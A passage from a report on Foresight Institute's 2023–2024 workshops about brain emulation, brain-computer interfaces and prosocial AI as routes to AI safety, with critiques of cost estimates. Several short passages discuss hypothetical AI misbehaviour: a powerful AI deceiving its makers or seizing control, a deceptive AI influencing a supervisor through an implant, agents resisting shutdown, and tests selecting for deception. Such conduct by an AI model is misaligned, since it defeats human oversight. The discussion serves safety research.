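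Their figures are a useful check on the workshop's timetables. The fastest electron microscopes they compared, built by a team at Princeton, cost about $500,000 each. One of them would take about 140 years to image a mouse brain. A hundred million dollars would buy 200, which could image the brain in about eight months. But a human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so the same microscopes would take almost 1,700 years to image one. McIntyre had proposed to do it in one year for less money. Finishing in ten years would take about 33,000 microscopes, costing nearly $17 billion.

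These are best-case numbers, because the Princeton speed is a projection and the calculation assumes that the laboratory can prepare and slice the tissue without serious damage. At 2023 prices, storing the raw images without compression would add about $940,000 for a mouse brain and $2.3 billion for a human one. Expansion microscopy might be faster, but Collins and colleagues noted that nobody yet had a high-throughput system for mapping connections with it. It also makes the tissue awkwardly large, and a human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long.

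They considered image processing an even larger bottleneck than imaging. But RoboEM's developers estimated that their program corrected tracing errors at one four-hundredth of the cost of human workers, with about as many mistakes. If that saving applied to all of Wellcome's estimate for checking a mouse connectome, which is doubtful, the cost would fall from billions of dollars to roughly $18–53 million.

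The preprint covers less than the group had promised. The award was for a survey of methods "explicitly aimed at gathering enough data for functional emulation", including the imaging of membrane proteins. Identifying every synapse is enough for a wiring diagram, but Dalrymple's plan also needed the proteins. The calculations cover only electron microscopy and expansion microscopy with light sheets, so they do not test Collins's claim at the workshop that a single X-ray beam at a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, might image an entire human brain in about a year.

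### Starting with the smallest nervous system

The second-place group, which included Koene, Bentley and Andregg, wanted to test structure-to-function translation on a simple biological system. It would emulate the system, measure how good the emulation was, work out what information was missing, fix the method and move on to a harder system. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 6* describes starting with neural systems that researchers already understand, as Koene advised in his talk.

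The group wanted an animal with fewer neurons than *C. elegans*, but neurons more like ours. They also wanted it to be transparent, so that researchers could watch its cells, and easy to give a memory. The presenter suggested two microscopic animals, rotifers and tardigrades. Another suggestion was using light to write and read engrams, the physical traces of memories, in a slice of human brain.

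Memory would make a fairly clear test. Researchers could teach an animal to respond to a signal, preserve and scan its brain, and see whether the model responds too. They would also need to do this with an untrained animal, because if the models respond with or without training, they have not captured the memory. Measuring the rest of the emulation is harder. An article from the McGovern Institute at MIT reports that scientists do not agree on what "good enough" means for an emulation. The group could use the 2008 roadmap's looser standard, recording the same animal several times under the same conditions and checking whether the model differs from the animal by more than the recordings differ from one another.

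Decades of work on *C. elegans*, the first animal to have a complete connectome, would not transfer to a tardigrade. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, considers a small worm the best-grounded path to emulation. If researchers have not managed to emulate the worm because they cannot infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape, switching to an animal with a hundred fewer neurons will not help much.

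Success would still have been important. It would have shown that, for at least one animal, a scan of dead tissue contains a learned memory and that researchers know how to recover it. It would have been much weaker evidence about people, whose brains have hundreds of millions of times as many neurons and therefore far more room for small errors to accumulate. A well-run failure would also have been worth the money, because it would have been stronger evidence against the faster human timetables than the underfunded attempts on the worm are.

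The $2,000 was to pay a contributor to write a full experimental specification and submit it for funding. It is unclear whether anyone finished the specification. The group aimed to raise $600,000 for software tools and $2 million for the biology. The idea came up again in *Group 13*, a Foresight Institute recording from the 2025 workshop titled "Hi-Fi Emulations of the Simplest Neural Systems".

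### Practising where the answer is known

Two of the other groups wanted to practise on artificial neural networks before using animals. An engineer can inspect every connection in such a network, so it is easy to check whether a reconstruction is right.

The Neural Pretty-Printer, whose list of interested people included Sandberg, McIntyre and Thiergart, would work backwards from a network to a fake brain scan. According to Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 1*, software would first convert the network into a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment model, which divides each neuron into segments and calculates the electrical currents across each segment's membrane. It would then draw the neurons and synapses in three dimensions and add noise to make the result resemble a microscope image. Researchers would try to recover the original network from the picture. They could hide part of it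 and see whether their software filled the gap correctly, or give the original and reconstructed networks the same inputs and compare the outputs.

One obstacle was drawing thousands of branching cells without any of them running through each other. Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey, who offered to help with the modelling, had described a possible solution in his talk. He simulates brain tissue growing from a single precursor cell, so its structure develops somewhat as it would in nature.

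In the simpler ML Analogue project, an imaging researcher and a machine-learning engineer would remove information from a trained network to imitate the gaps in real scans, then try to restore its performance. The Foresight Institute's muddled summary mentions residual networks, in which each layer adds a small change to its input and passes on the result. Those networks tolerate damage well, so recovery would look easier than it might be in a brain.

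Either project could have exposed a bad reconstruction method without the expense of scanning real tissue, because software that cannot recover a network from an imitation scan made by its own designers has little chance with a real one. But passing the test would have shown only that the method works when the brain contains what the designers put in the scan. For example, a synthetic scan made without extrasynaptic signals cannot show that those signals matter. The Pretty-Printer group recognized this problem with glia and planned to update its model as biologists learned more.

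The proposal that came last in the vote was to build models that include glia and signals outside synapses, and fit them to existing data. Foresight called the area largely unexplored, though a model of astrocytes in working memory had appeared in 2022. A successful first attempt, costing $3 million, might have shown which glial processes an emulation can safely ignore, which would have been valuable to every hi-fi project. The complete model would take 50 years and arrive around 2073, nearly a decade after Sandberg's median date for emulation itself.

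### Copying a mouse from recordings of its life

The lo-fi mouse group hoped to get around most of this biology. Its list included Cannell, Long and the independent writer Gwern Branwen. They assumed that a suitable AI model of a mouse brain exists and that machine learning can find it, even if nobody understands the neuroscience. The plan had four parts:

1. Record everything the mouse experiences during its life, on video and audio.
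2. Use a differentiable generative model, which software can adjust step by step to reduce its errors, to infer an artificial neural network that would produce the mouse's behaviour.
3. Run that network as a virtual twin of the mouse.
4. At about two years old, give the mouse new tasks, compare its reactions with the twin's, and check the twin against a scan of the mouse's connectome.

The new tasks are the best part of the design, because a model can reproduce old recordings without having learned much about the animal. But the group would need a stricter comparison than the published summaries describe. Laboratory mice of the same strain are genetically almost identical and behave alike, so a model of an average mouse might predict many of this mouse's reactions. To show that it had uploaded this particular mouse, the group would need the twin to predict those reactions better than a model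 trained on the mouse's littermates.

Video and audio also miss much of what matters to a mouse, which finds its way largely by smell and with its whiskers. If two mice behave the same way for different reasons, the recordings may not show the difference. Thiergart's worry about networks trained on human neural activity applies here too.

The connectome scan was supposed to supply the missing evidence, but its purpose is unclear. In the Foresight Institute's report, the scan verifies that the twin is equivalent to the mouse, but in the institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4*, it seems to help make the twin equivalent. If the group had used the scan to build the twin, it could no longer serve as an independent test. A match would also be hard to define, because a network inferred from behaviour need not have one unit for each neuron, so it may contain nothing to compare with a particular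 cell.

Cost was also a problem. Wellcome's estimate for imaging a mouse brain was at least twenty times the project's whole budget. Google Research joined a $33 million project to map 2–3% of a mouse brain over five years. Twenty of the cheaper microscopes that Collins and colleagues describe would cost $10 million and still need seven years to image one mouse brain. The group suggested scanning only selected parts at high resolution, which could cut the cost a lot but would also weaken the check, since errors could remain in the parts that nobody scanned.

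If the twin had passed a fair test, that would have been strong evidence that behaviour reveals more about an individual mind than most neuroscientists expect. For AI safety, it would matter most whether the method preserves values, and a mouse is a poor subject for testing that. The workshop's concern about cruelty to virtual laboratory animals would also apply, since a faithful copy of a mouse might suffer as a mouse does.

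The proposal came sixth, but Foresight kept pursuing the idea. It later funded a rodent project by Mitelut, a neuroscientist who wanted to combine behavioural and neural data, and planned a $1 million mouse prize. Participants in the 2024 workshop also re-estimated the cost of a lo-fi mouse.

### Choosing among uses of brain-computer interfaces

The group in third place did not propose to emulate anyone. It wanted to find out which uses of BCIs could improve the chances of alignment before AGI arrived. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5* lists three possible experiments:

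- **Enhancement.** Use BCIs to increase what people can do.
- **A choke point.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Trained on human brain states, it might prevent a superintelligent AI from representing anything a human brain could not.
- **A stand-in for human judgement.** Train a generative model on brain data and let it evaluate an AI's behaviour in place of a person.

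Even successful experiments would have left the main safety questions open. A BCI that improves someone's memory would help AI developers as much as alignment researchers. The choke point might keep an AI's thoughts human, but humans can plan massacres. The stand-in could match its human subjects on thousands of ordinary cases and still be wrong about the unfamiliar ones that matter most, especially if a powerful AI was looking for actions it would misjudge.

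With so many untested ideas and little money, the group treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull may pay out and also gives some information about that machine, so the gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others. The group proposed to use an upper confidence bound rule. In its standard form, you try every option once, then repeatedly choose the option with the highest score:

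**score = average result so far + √(2 ln N / n)**

Here *N* is the total number of trials, *n* is the number of trials of that option, and results run from 0 for failure to 1 for success. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as you test an option and grows slowly while you test others.

Suppose a funder has paid for ten trials of the group's three ideas, with these invented results:

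| Idea | Trials | Successes | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Choke point | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Stand-in | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The rule chooses the stand-in for the eleventh trial, even though the stand-in failed its only test, because one failure is little evidence. If the stand-in fails again, its score drops to 1.55. The choke point then scores 1.59 and enhancement 1.58, so the rule chooses the choke point next, although enhancement has the best record.

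BCI experiments are much slower and more expensive than plays on a slot machine. At up to $1 million and six months each, ten trials could cost $10 million and take five years if the funder waited for each result before choosing again. Thiergart estimated that dangerous AI was only five years away. The group wanted to run its first experiments in parallel, which saves time but means choosing them before there are any results to learn from. Even after ten trials, the bonuses in the example are still larger than the averages, so the formula mostly selects whatever the funder has tried least, which the funder could do without a formula.

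A slot machine also pays out in money, whereas nobody can observe how much a BCI experiment has reduced the risk from AI, so the group would have to score a substitute, such as performance on a memory test. The group would count the project as successful if it debunked most BCI methods or invented new ones. A decisive negative result would therefore be valuable, but it would score zero under the rule. The rule also assumes that an option's odds stay the same, but better implants could make a failed idea work two years later.

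The algorithm limits how much a gambler loses, over many plays, compared with always playing the best machine. The Foresight Institute overstated this when it wrote that the algorithm would maximize the probability of overall success. A funder looking for one approach that works very well has a different problem, and might reasonably accept many wasted trials to find that approach. The group's advice to try many things cheaply and then narrow down is sensible without the mathematics, and the neurotechnology workshop in January had reached much the same conclusion.

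The plan could also have failed because of hardware. Sumner Norman of Caltech, a member of the group, agreed in a comment on the *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* that BCIs based on electrodes do not scale. He had high hopes for the next generation but conceded that it might come too late, depending on AGI timelines. He still thought the technology was worth developing, because the work draws mostly on money and expertise that would not otherwise go to alignment. Judd Rosenblatt, another member, was already funding some of this work. Berg (2023), in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach*, explains that Rosenblatt's company, AE Studio, began by investing the profits from its consulting business in BCI technology.

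The group planned to spend its $1,000 on a technology tree that would map present and expected BCI capabilities and how much each might reduce the risk from AI. Foresight already had an interactive tree for neurotechnology in general. It is unclear whether the group completed the one for AI safety.

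## The 2024 workshop: four routes from neuroscience to safer AI

Foresight's second workshop took place on 21 and 22 May 2024 at Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California. About sixty people came, twice as many as the year before, and Duettmann and Sandberg chaired it again. The 2023 meeting had concentrated on emulation, but according to Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), the organisers now wanted to hear about any neurotechnology that could advance safely and soon enough to matter if AGI was close.

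*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) lists participants from OpenAI, the funder Open Philanthropy, the brain-mapping company E11 Bio, the BCI company Science, and Bootstrap Bio, which works on gene editing. AE Studio and the technology company Protocol Labs helped pay for junior researchers to attend. Jan Kirchner of OpenAI was the only person on the list from a leading AI developer, a weakness in a meeting about changing how companies build AI. After three rounds of talks, participants voted on approaches and split into groups to work on them.

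Rao also published a survey on the main barrier to emulation research. The options included a lack of funding, of neuroscience expertise, of paradigms or startups to guide the work, and of interest from the wider AI safety community. The chart's scale stops at 12, so if it counts people, no barrier got votes from much more than a fifth of those present. Apart from "other", no option covered a technical problem, such as working out from a scan what a neuron does. The survey therefore doesn't show whether participants thought the science or the lack of support was the bigger obstacle.

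Sandberg advised winning support by treating critics as an unpaid focus group. He sorted their objections into ethical concerns, technological limits and the lack of a clear definition of success, and suggested responding with better benchmarks, technical work and workshops on ethics. This is sensible, but criticism only helps if researchers are willing to change their plans in response. Some critics think emulation will arrive too late to matter, an objection that better benchmarks do not address.

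Koene had made some progress on defining success, reducing the criteria for an emulation to eight. He also described a platform where researchers could practise turning brain maps into working models. Foresight Institute (2024) had put the launch of the new roadmap on the programme, but the working group estimated that it needed a few more months. Its members also worried that a roadmap could commit the field to methods that would soon be out of date.

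The participants compared four routes to safer AI. This table condenses the benefits and risks they listed:

| Route | What it would produce | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation | A copy of a human brain, built from a detailed scan | Solves alignment, because a good enough copy of a person has human values; reveals the biology of social behaviour; keeps people competitive with AI; helps against other catastrophes | Very difficult; may arrive after AGI; early versions would be incomplete |
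| Lo-fi emulation | A model trained on recordings of brains and behaviour | Human-like AI that engineers can modify with current tools; easier to interpret; could correct a hi-fi emulation; feasible even if AGI is fairly close | Too little data; failure in situations the data do not cover; abuse of the data and models; uncertainty about whether the model can suffer |
| BCIs and human enhancement | People who are more intelligent or better connected to AI | A better chance of solving alignment; faster progress on the other routes | Faster development of unsafe AGI; concentration of power; changed values; harm to mental health |
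| Prosocial AI | AI with mechanisms such as empathy and self-modelling | Solves alignment and makes AI more capable; AI that understands and likes people; faster progress on other alignment work | Danger if it fails; AI that understands feelings without caring about them; lack of interest from AI developers |

### Whether a copied person would be safe

The safety argument for hi-fi emulation is that a faithful copy of a person would already have human values. The roadmap group called such minds "aligned by default".

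Bostrom had given two other reasons to prefer emulation, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses them alongside this one. People have long experience of reasoning about other people, so they should be able to understand an emulation. They should also be able to see it coming, because it requires so much scanning equipment. Mineault and colleagues, several of whom attended the workshop, find a flaw in each reason. It may be hard to reason about a mind that runs much faster than a human one, crude emulations could speed up work on better ones, and human motives include aggression and a desire for power. They reply that emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives.

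This answer is fair, but it supports a much weaker claim than that emulation "solves alignment". People wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and very intelligent people can do great harm. Copying someone admirable would help, though Mineault and colleagues point out that even choosing Gandhi would raise difficult questions about identity and values. As an example, workshop participants suggested using emulation to design a singleton, which usually means a single agent that no rival can stop. That makes the choice of whom to copy more dangerous, since ordinary people are safe to live with in large part because others can stop them.

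The copy also has to be accurate. Daniel Berger of Harvard presented a reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which contained about 50,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The data took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. A wiring map could also miss some signals, including those Bentley had described. P.K. Douglas of Neurotrust AI proposed another kind that it could miss, in which nerve fibres in the brain's white matter affect one another through their electric fields.

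*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that small mistakes in an emulation's rules for how synapses change could alter the person's personality. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and a difference in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem like the same person after years on a drug. Its makers would then have a mind with roughly human values, but they wouldn't know which values had changed.

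Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford accepted that a successful emulation would start with human values, and her talk was about what would happen to those values afterwards. People could copy emulations, and emulations might copy themselves, so she treated them as replicators, things that natural selection can act on. She asked which entities selection would act on, which would benefit in the long run, and which would adapt as a result.

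Selection can change which values are common in a population even if no individual's values change. In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000 emulations are eager to copy themselves and do so every month, as do their copies, while the other 990 copy themselves once a year. After a year there would be about 41,000 eager copiers and 2,000 others. Even if every emulation were still as faithful to its original as on the first day, about 95% would have an attitude that only 1% had at the start.

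Copying on this scale is unlikely soon, given the hardware it would take. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips. Whoever owned the chips could decide which emulations to copy, which fits Avramidou's view that people can shape the environment to get a good result. She wanted people to consider what incentives emulations might have to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with humans, and to shape the environment so that humans benefit too.

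Keeping emulations concerned for humanity would take care. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on natural selection and advanced AI, notes that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. If companies copy the most productive emulations, as Hanson expects, selection will favour the traits that make them productive, which may not include concern for humanity.

Safety tests could cause a similar problem. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models populations of beliefs that each have a test score and a separate true value, and studies how repeated testing can make deceptive beliefs take over. The simulation concerns AI models in general, but a project that kept only the emulations that passed its tests would also be selecting for the ability to pass tests.

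Weak selection may not keep values stable either. Hanson argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that human cultures now change faster and under weaker selection than they did centuries ago, so their norms may be drifting away from the norms that sustain a society. Emulated people would presumably bring some of that culture with them.

Alignment by default is most believable for one carefully chosen person, copied accurately and run for a short time at normal speed. But Salamon's plan for using emulations against the danger from AGI needed many of them to work very fast, for what would feel to them like centuries. No one has lived like that, so ordinary human behaviour is a poor guide to how the emulations would turn out.

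### Learning a mind from recordings

Mineault and colleagues explain why training a model on brain data, as lo-fi emulation does, might make it safer. Only a small proportion of the possible systems that behave intelligently are safe for people. If engineers require a model to match human brain activity as well as human behaviour, they may rule out many of the unsafe ones. Mineault and colleagues say this premise needs careful examination, because the models use much the same methods as ordinary AI.

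At the workshop, Patrick Mineault proposed building foundation models of the brain, which are large models trained on a broad range of data and usable for many purposes. He was interested in what he called virtual neuroscience, in which researchers could inspect every part of a simulated brain, switch parts off and repeat an experiment exactly, with fewer animals and much less waiting.

He thought there might already be nearly enough data, and equated a million hours of neural recordings with a trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. Large language models train on trillions of them. A million hours is 3.6 billion seconds, so he was counting each second of recording as about 280 tokens.

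Whether that is reasonable depends on how you divide brain activity into tokens. Csaky describes one method in another Foresight talk, *Scaling Next-Brain-Token Prediction*. Software compresses the recording into a series of tokens, and a model learns to predict the next one. A device that takes 100 readings a second from each of 100 sensors would produce 10,000 numbers a second, so at Mineault's rate each token has to summarise 36 of them. If every number had its own token, the same million hours would yield 36 trillion tokens without containing any more information. The comparison with language models is therefore very loose.

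The number of hours is also doubtful. Six months after the workshop, Mineault and colleagues found only about 100,000 hours of neural data in freely accessible archives. At 280 tokens a second, that is 100 billion tokens, a tenth of the amount in his talk. Both figures could be right if the million hours included recordings that hospitals and laboratories keep private.

Most of the available recordings were not made with emulation in mind. The largest share by hours comes from electrodes that doctors place inside the brains of epilepsy patients, often for a week at a time. Recordings of single neurons come mainly from zebrafish and mice and total about 3.3 million neuron-hours (one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for an hour). That is equivalent to recording all 86 billion neurons of a human brain for about a seventh of a second.

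A model may not need data from every neuron, because neurons tend to act together. Mineault and colleagues estimated that neural activity in *C. elegans* has about 30 independent dimensions, a tenth of the number of neurons. For the mouse, which has tens of millions of neurons, their estimates ranged from 10,000 to a million dimensions. The Transmitter reports that researchers can find the same collective patterns in different sets of neurons and in different individuals. This supports Mineault's plan to combine recordings from many animals.

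Later models also support it. According to The Transmitter, researchers published a model in April 2025 that had learned from about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. It predicted new mice's responses to unfamiliar stimuli. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans that predicts how human brains respond to sights, sounds and language. Stanford's Enigma Project also includes animals' behaviour in the training data for its models, which have about a billion parameters. The results on perception are impressive, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would share a person's values.

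Aurelia Song of Nectome described two ways to apply foundation models to emulation. One would use only functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and would produce something like a video model of the brain. The other would model the connections in a connectome. Song expected a combination to work best and was encouraged by the success of foundation models in weather forecasting.

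The fMRI-only version seems much less likely to reproduce an individual. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that coarse brain measurements average over thousands or millions of neurons, so many sets of synaptic rules could produce the same readings. A connectome would narrow the possibilities. Mineault and colleagues report that several groups have made their models generalise better by adding such constraints.

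Thiergart worried about networks trained on neural activity because they can generalise poorly. Mineault and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which can fail in rare situations that their training data barely included. For a powerful AI, the important situations include chances to deceive its makers or seize control, which brain scans of volunteers watching films don't cover.

They suggest filling some of the gaps with extra training in a virtual environment, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. But someone would then have to choose rewards that reliably produce good behaviour, which is a large part of the alignment problem that brain data was supposed to help with.

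The lo-fi group proposed testing its models with causal interventions. Researchers could, for example, change the activity of a brain area, make the same change in the model, and see whether both respond the same way. This is a stricter test than matching old recordings, though there are limits to what researchers could do to a human volunteer.

It would also be hard to tell whether a lo-fi model could suffer. A hi-fi emulation would resemble a person closely enough to deserve the benefit of the doubt, as Long had argued in 2023, but a lo-fi model might produce the same behaviour in a different way. Janis Hesse of UC Berkeley told the workshop that conscious perception may occur only during waves of feedback, when the brain generates predictions from its model of the world. If he is right, two models could behave alike even though only one is conscious. Their makers could unknowingly face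 the conflict between safety and ethical treatment that Bradley and Saad describe.

The hi-fi group thought its route was safer than lo-fi, although Rao does not say why the group thought this. The problems with generalisation and suffering are good reasons to think so. The two groups also disagreed about how much biology an emulation needs. The lo-fi group hoped to bypass mechanistic models of the brain, while Chklovskii thought hi-fi emulation needed a better model of the neuron, because existing ones were either too simple or too detailed.

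Hi-fi would probably be safer if both worked, but participants feared it would come too late. The hi-fi group thought combining the methods could help, and participants suggested using recordings to correct an emulation built from a scan.

### Making people more capable

The enhancement group included Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI, the Stanford neuroscientist E.J. Chichilnisky and two people from Bootstrap Bio. They considered editing the genes of embryos, gene therapy for adults, and BCIs that would improve the brain's connections or add to its capacity. They argued that people may not currently be intelligent enough to solve alignment. If so, hiring more researchers might not be enough, but making some of them much better at solving problems could be.

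The group acknowledged that enhancement could also benefit AGI developers, which is also true of the BCI experiments proposed in 2023. Enhancement reduces the danger only if extra intelligence helps alignment more than it helps AGI development. This is plausible, because developers can make a lot of progress by buying more computers, while alignment may depend more on new ideas. But it is hard to test in advance. Embryo editing would also take about two decades to help, because the child would have to grow up and train as a researcher.

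Enhancement also shares some of emulation's problems. Participants worried that people with altered brains might change their values, suffer mental illness or behave unpredictably. Evidence about ordinary people would be less useful for predicting what people with altered brains would do.

Rao considered BCIs and other ways of changing living brains an expensive, slow and risky route to alignment, but companies were making progress. Neuralink had said that its long-term aim was enhancement, and Synchron had connected a trial participant's implant to GPT-4, letting the participant respond to the AI's prompts.

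Choosing a response through an implant is very far from becoming more intelligent. Chichilnisky's research shows how difficult it is to send useful signals into the nervous system. He studies implants for people with degenerated retinas, which would stimulate the surviving cells to send artificial visual signals to the brain. He told the workshop that existing implants were ineffective and that much more research was needed. The retina has many types of cell that process images differently and send signals to different places, so a device has to give each type the right signal. An implant that improved someone's reasoning would probably have to do something harder, in a part of the brain that scientists understand less well.

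Kirchner warned that people could still be in danger even with a direct connection to AI. He thought superhuman AI might arrive soon, and he separated the technical problem of aligning it to a target from the philosophical problem of choosing the target. He compared the difficulty of keeping up with AI to the input-output problem in neurotechnology, which is how to get enough information into and out of a brain. Uploading or BCIs might help with that.

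A faster connection between a brain implant and an AI would let a person receive more of what the AI produces, but it would not make them better at judging whether it was true. Kirchner's talk was about weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a weaker supervisor can get good behaviour from a stronger AI. A person with an implant could still be weaker than the AI they supervise. If the implant can send signals into the brain, a deceptive AI might also be able to use it to influence its supervisor.

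### Building social behaviour into AI

The prosocial route would give AI the mechanisms that help people get along. Mineault and colleagues favour copying selectively, because a copy of a whole brain would include human faults. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio hoped that brain maps would reveal the circuits behind social instincts, so that AI designers could learn from them.

AE Studio had begun experiments based on Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. The brain uses a rough model of the body to control movement. Graziano proposes that it also uses a rough model of its own attention to predict and control what it attends to. Modelling other people's attention seems to involve some of the same brain systems, so learning to model one's own attention may help with modelling theirs, and vice versa.

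Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio told the workshop about artificial networks that model themselves. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, published the experiments in July, with de Lucena and Graziano among the co-authors. They took networks that classify images or text and gave them the additional task of predicting the activity of some of their own hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Training minimised a combined error:

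**total error = w₁ × classification error + w₂ × average of (predicted activity − actual activity)²**

The weights *w₁* and *w₂* set the importance of each task. A network can reduce the second error by getting better at prediction or by making its own activity easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the network to do some of the latter, which would make it simpler.

They measured simplicity in two ways. One was the spread of the connection strengths in the network's last layer, since a narrow spread means many connections are close to zero and have little effect. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates how many parameters the network effectively uses. Before measuring, they removed the self-predicting outputs so that the networks had the same structure. They ran each version ten times.

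| Task | Network | Importance of self-modelling (*w₂*) | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Simple network with 64, 128, 256 or 512 hidden units | 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 | Generally lower on both measures | Almost unchanged, but the two smallest networks often failed to learn at 20 and 50 |
| Small colour pictures | ResNet18, a standard image network | 0.5, 1 or 2 | Lower on both measures | No improvement |
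| Film reviews | Small text network with 128 hidden units | 100 or 500 | Lower on both measures | Slightly better |

Giving self-modelling more importance consistently lowered the RLCT, except in the small networks that failed to learn. The pattern across three tasks is fairly convincing, although the RLCT is hard to estimate and the team chose its settings partly by judging the shape of error curves. De Lucena said that self-modelling differed from other ways of simplifying a network. But the published comparison was with networks that had no self-model, so we do not know whether a standard method would have worked as well.

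The connection to safety is much weaker. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that networks that model themselves should be easier for others to predict, and therefore better at cooperating. They did not test this, and sorting film reviews does not involve cooperation, but they cite earlier work in which an attention schema greatly improved the performance of artificial agents that had to work together.

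Cooperating well is also different from being kind. In one of their examples, a pride of lions hunts better because each lion can predict what the others will do, but this cooperation does not benefit the prey. An AI that its human supervisors could predict more easily would be useful even if it did not care about them. However, nobody measured in these experiments whether a person or another network could predict the simpler networks better.

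The workshop's prosocial group distinguished cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Cognitive empathy alone is enough to con someone, so the group proposed combining attention schemas with agents that have to keep internal quantities, such as a store of energy, within safe limits. An agent that can come to harm might learn to care about harm to others, but it might also learn to protect itself at their expense, for instance by resisting people who want to turn it off. The group planned to test its agents in many situations and wanted them to show a strong aversion to harming humans.

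It also predicted a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the money or performance a developer gives up to make an AI safe, so a negative one would mean that safer AI also worked better, and companies would adopt it without much persuasion. In AE Studio's experiments, self-modelling usually left accuracy the same or reduced it slightly. If larger systems behave similarly, developers will need another reason to use self-modelling.

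## The 2024 cost and time estimates

Participants at the 2024 workshop also estimated what each route would cost and how long it would take. Rao published the results without any calculations, so it is hard to tell which costs participants counted. Rao names only three people in the hi-fi group, seven in the lo-fi group and four in the enhancement group, although all the groups met to put their figures together.

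Rao calls the numbers "ballpark estimates, for comparative purposes only" and says participants did not all agree on the timelines or details. They expected better microscopes and AI tools to shorten the work, perhaps considerably, but thought costs could go up or down. With more money, laboratories could also save time by developing several technologies at once.

| Route | Cost | Time | What would exist at the end |
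|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation, human | $2–4 billion | About 10 years | A human connectome with function added, running efficiently |
| Lo-fi emulation, mouse | Over $20 million | 4 years | A model trained on recordings of brain activity and behaviour |
| Lo-fi emulation, macaque | $100 million | 5–6 years | The same for a monkey |
| Lo-fi emulation, human | $1–2 billion | 7 years | The same for a person |
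| Germline editing | $10–100 million | Under 5 years | A baby with edited genes |
| Gene therapy for adults | Over $100 million | About 5–8 years | A technically feasible treatment |
| BCI | Over $1 billion | More than 5 years | A fast connection that reads from and writes to the brain |
| Prosocial AI | $1 million | 3 years | Prosocial methods working in larger models |

Even for comparing routes, the table needs care because its time estimates end at different points. The estimate for germline editing, which changes the genes of an embryo, is one of the shortest at five years, but it covers only the time until a child is born. That child would then have to grow up to become a researcher, and one born in 2029 would turn 25 in 2054. The estimate for adult gene therapy ends when the treatment is technically feasible, before anyone has shown that it makes people better at solving problems.

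Rao's $1 million estimate for prosocial AI covers only a first version that merges existing agents, which would take about a year. The three-year estimate is for the time until the method works in larger models, and Rao gives no cost for reaching that point.

Rao's short summary of the estimates also compares a hi-fi human emulation with a lo-fi mouse emulation, which makes lo-fi look 100 to 200 times cheaper. For a human brain, lo-fi would cost about half as much as hi-fi.

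### Figures that conflict

The working groups' own summaries often differ from the table. The lo-fi group estimated that studies of mice would cost $5–10 million, which is at most half the table's figure and close to the price of the 2023 mouse proposal. It expected a proof of principle in a non-mammal to cost $2.5–10 million and take two to four years. It estimated that comprehensive modelling of a human would take up to 20 years, compared with seven in the table.

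The estimates of seven and 20 years could both be right if the table refers to a cruder model, but Rao does not define either model. A project started in 2024 would finish in 2031 or 2044, and the 2031 model would be less likely to capture a person's values.

The hi-fi timetable is also unclear. The summary gives ten years, but the table gives about ten years for research on imaging, processing and translation, and about five years to construct the first emulation. If construction has to wait for the research, the total is about 15 years. The hi-fi group expected human data in 5 to 15 years, but an emulation would still have to be built from those data. Elsewhere Rao notes that hi-fi may take longer than short AGI timelines and adds "5-20yrs", without saying whether the range is for emulation or AGI.

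The costs are harder to reconcile. The hi-fi group estimated $30–400 million for a mouse connectome and billions for a human one. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so mapping it at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost $72–960 billion. To do it for $4 billion, a project would have to map each cubic millimetre for between 1/18 and 1/240 of the mouse price. Some reduction is reasonable, because a project has to develop its methods only once and can keep using the same microscopes. Rao gives no reason to expect a reduction this large, apart from a note that a custom X-ray beamline might cost only $10–20 million.

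### Storing the images of a human brain

Data storage is one of the bottlenecks Rao lists for hi-fi emulation, and Daniel Berger's talk provides the numbers to work out how serious it is. His team's images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex take up 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

**1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.7 million petabytes = 1.7 zettabytes**

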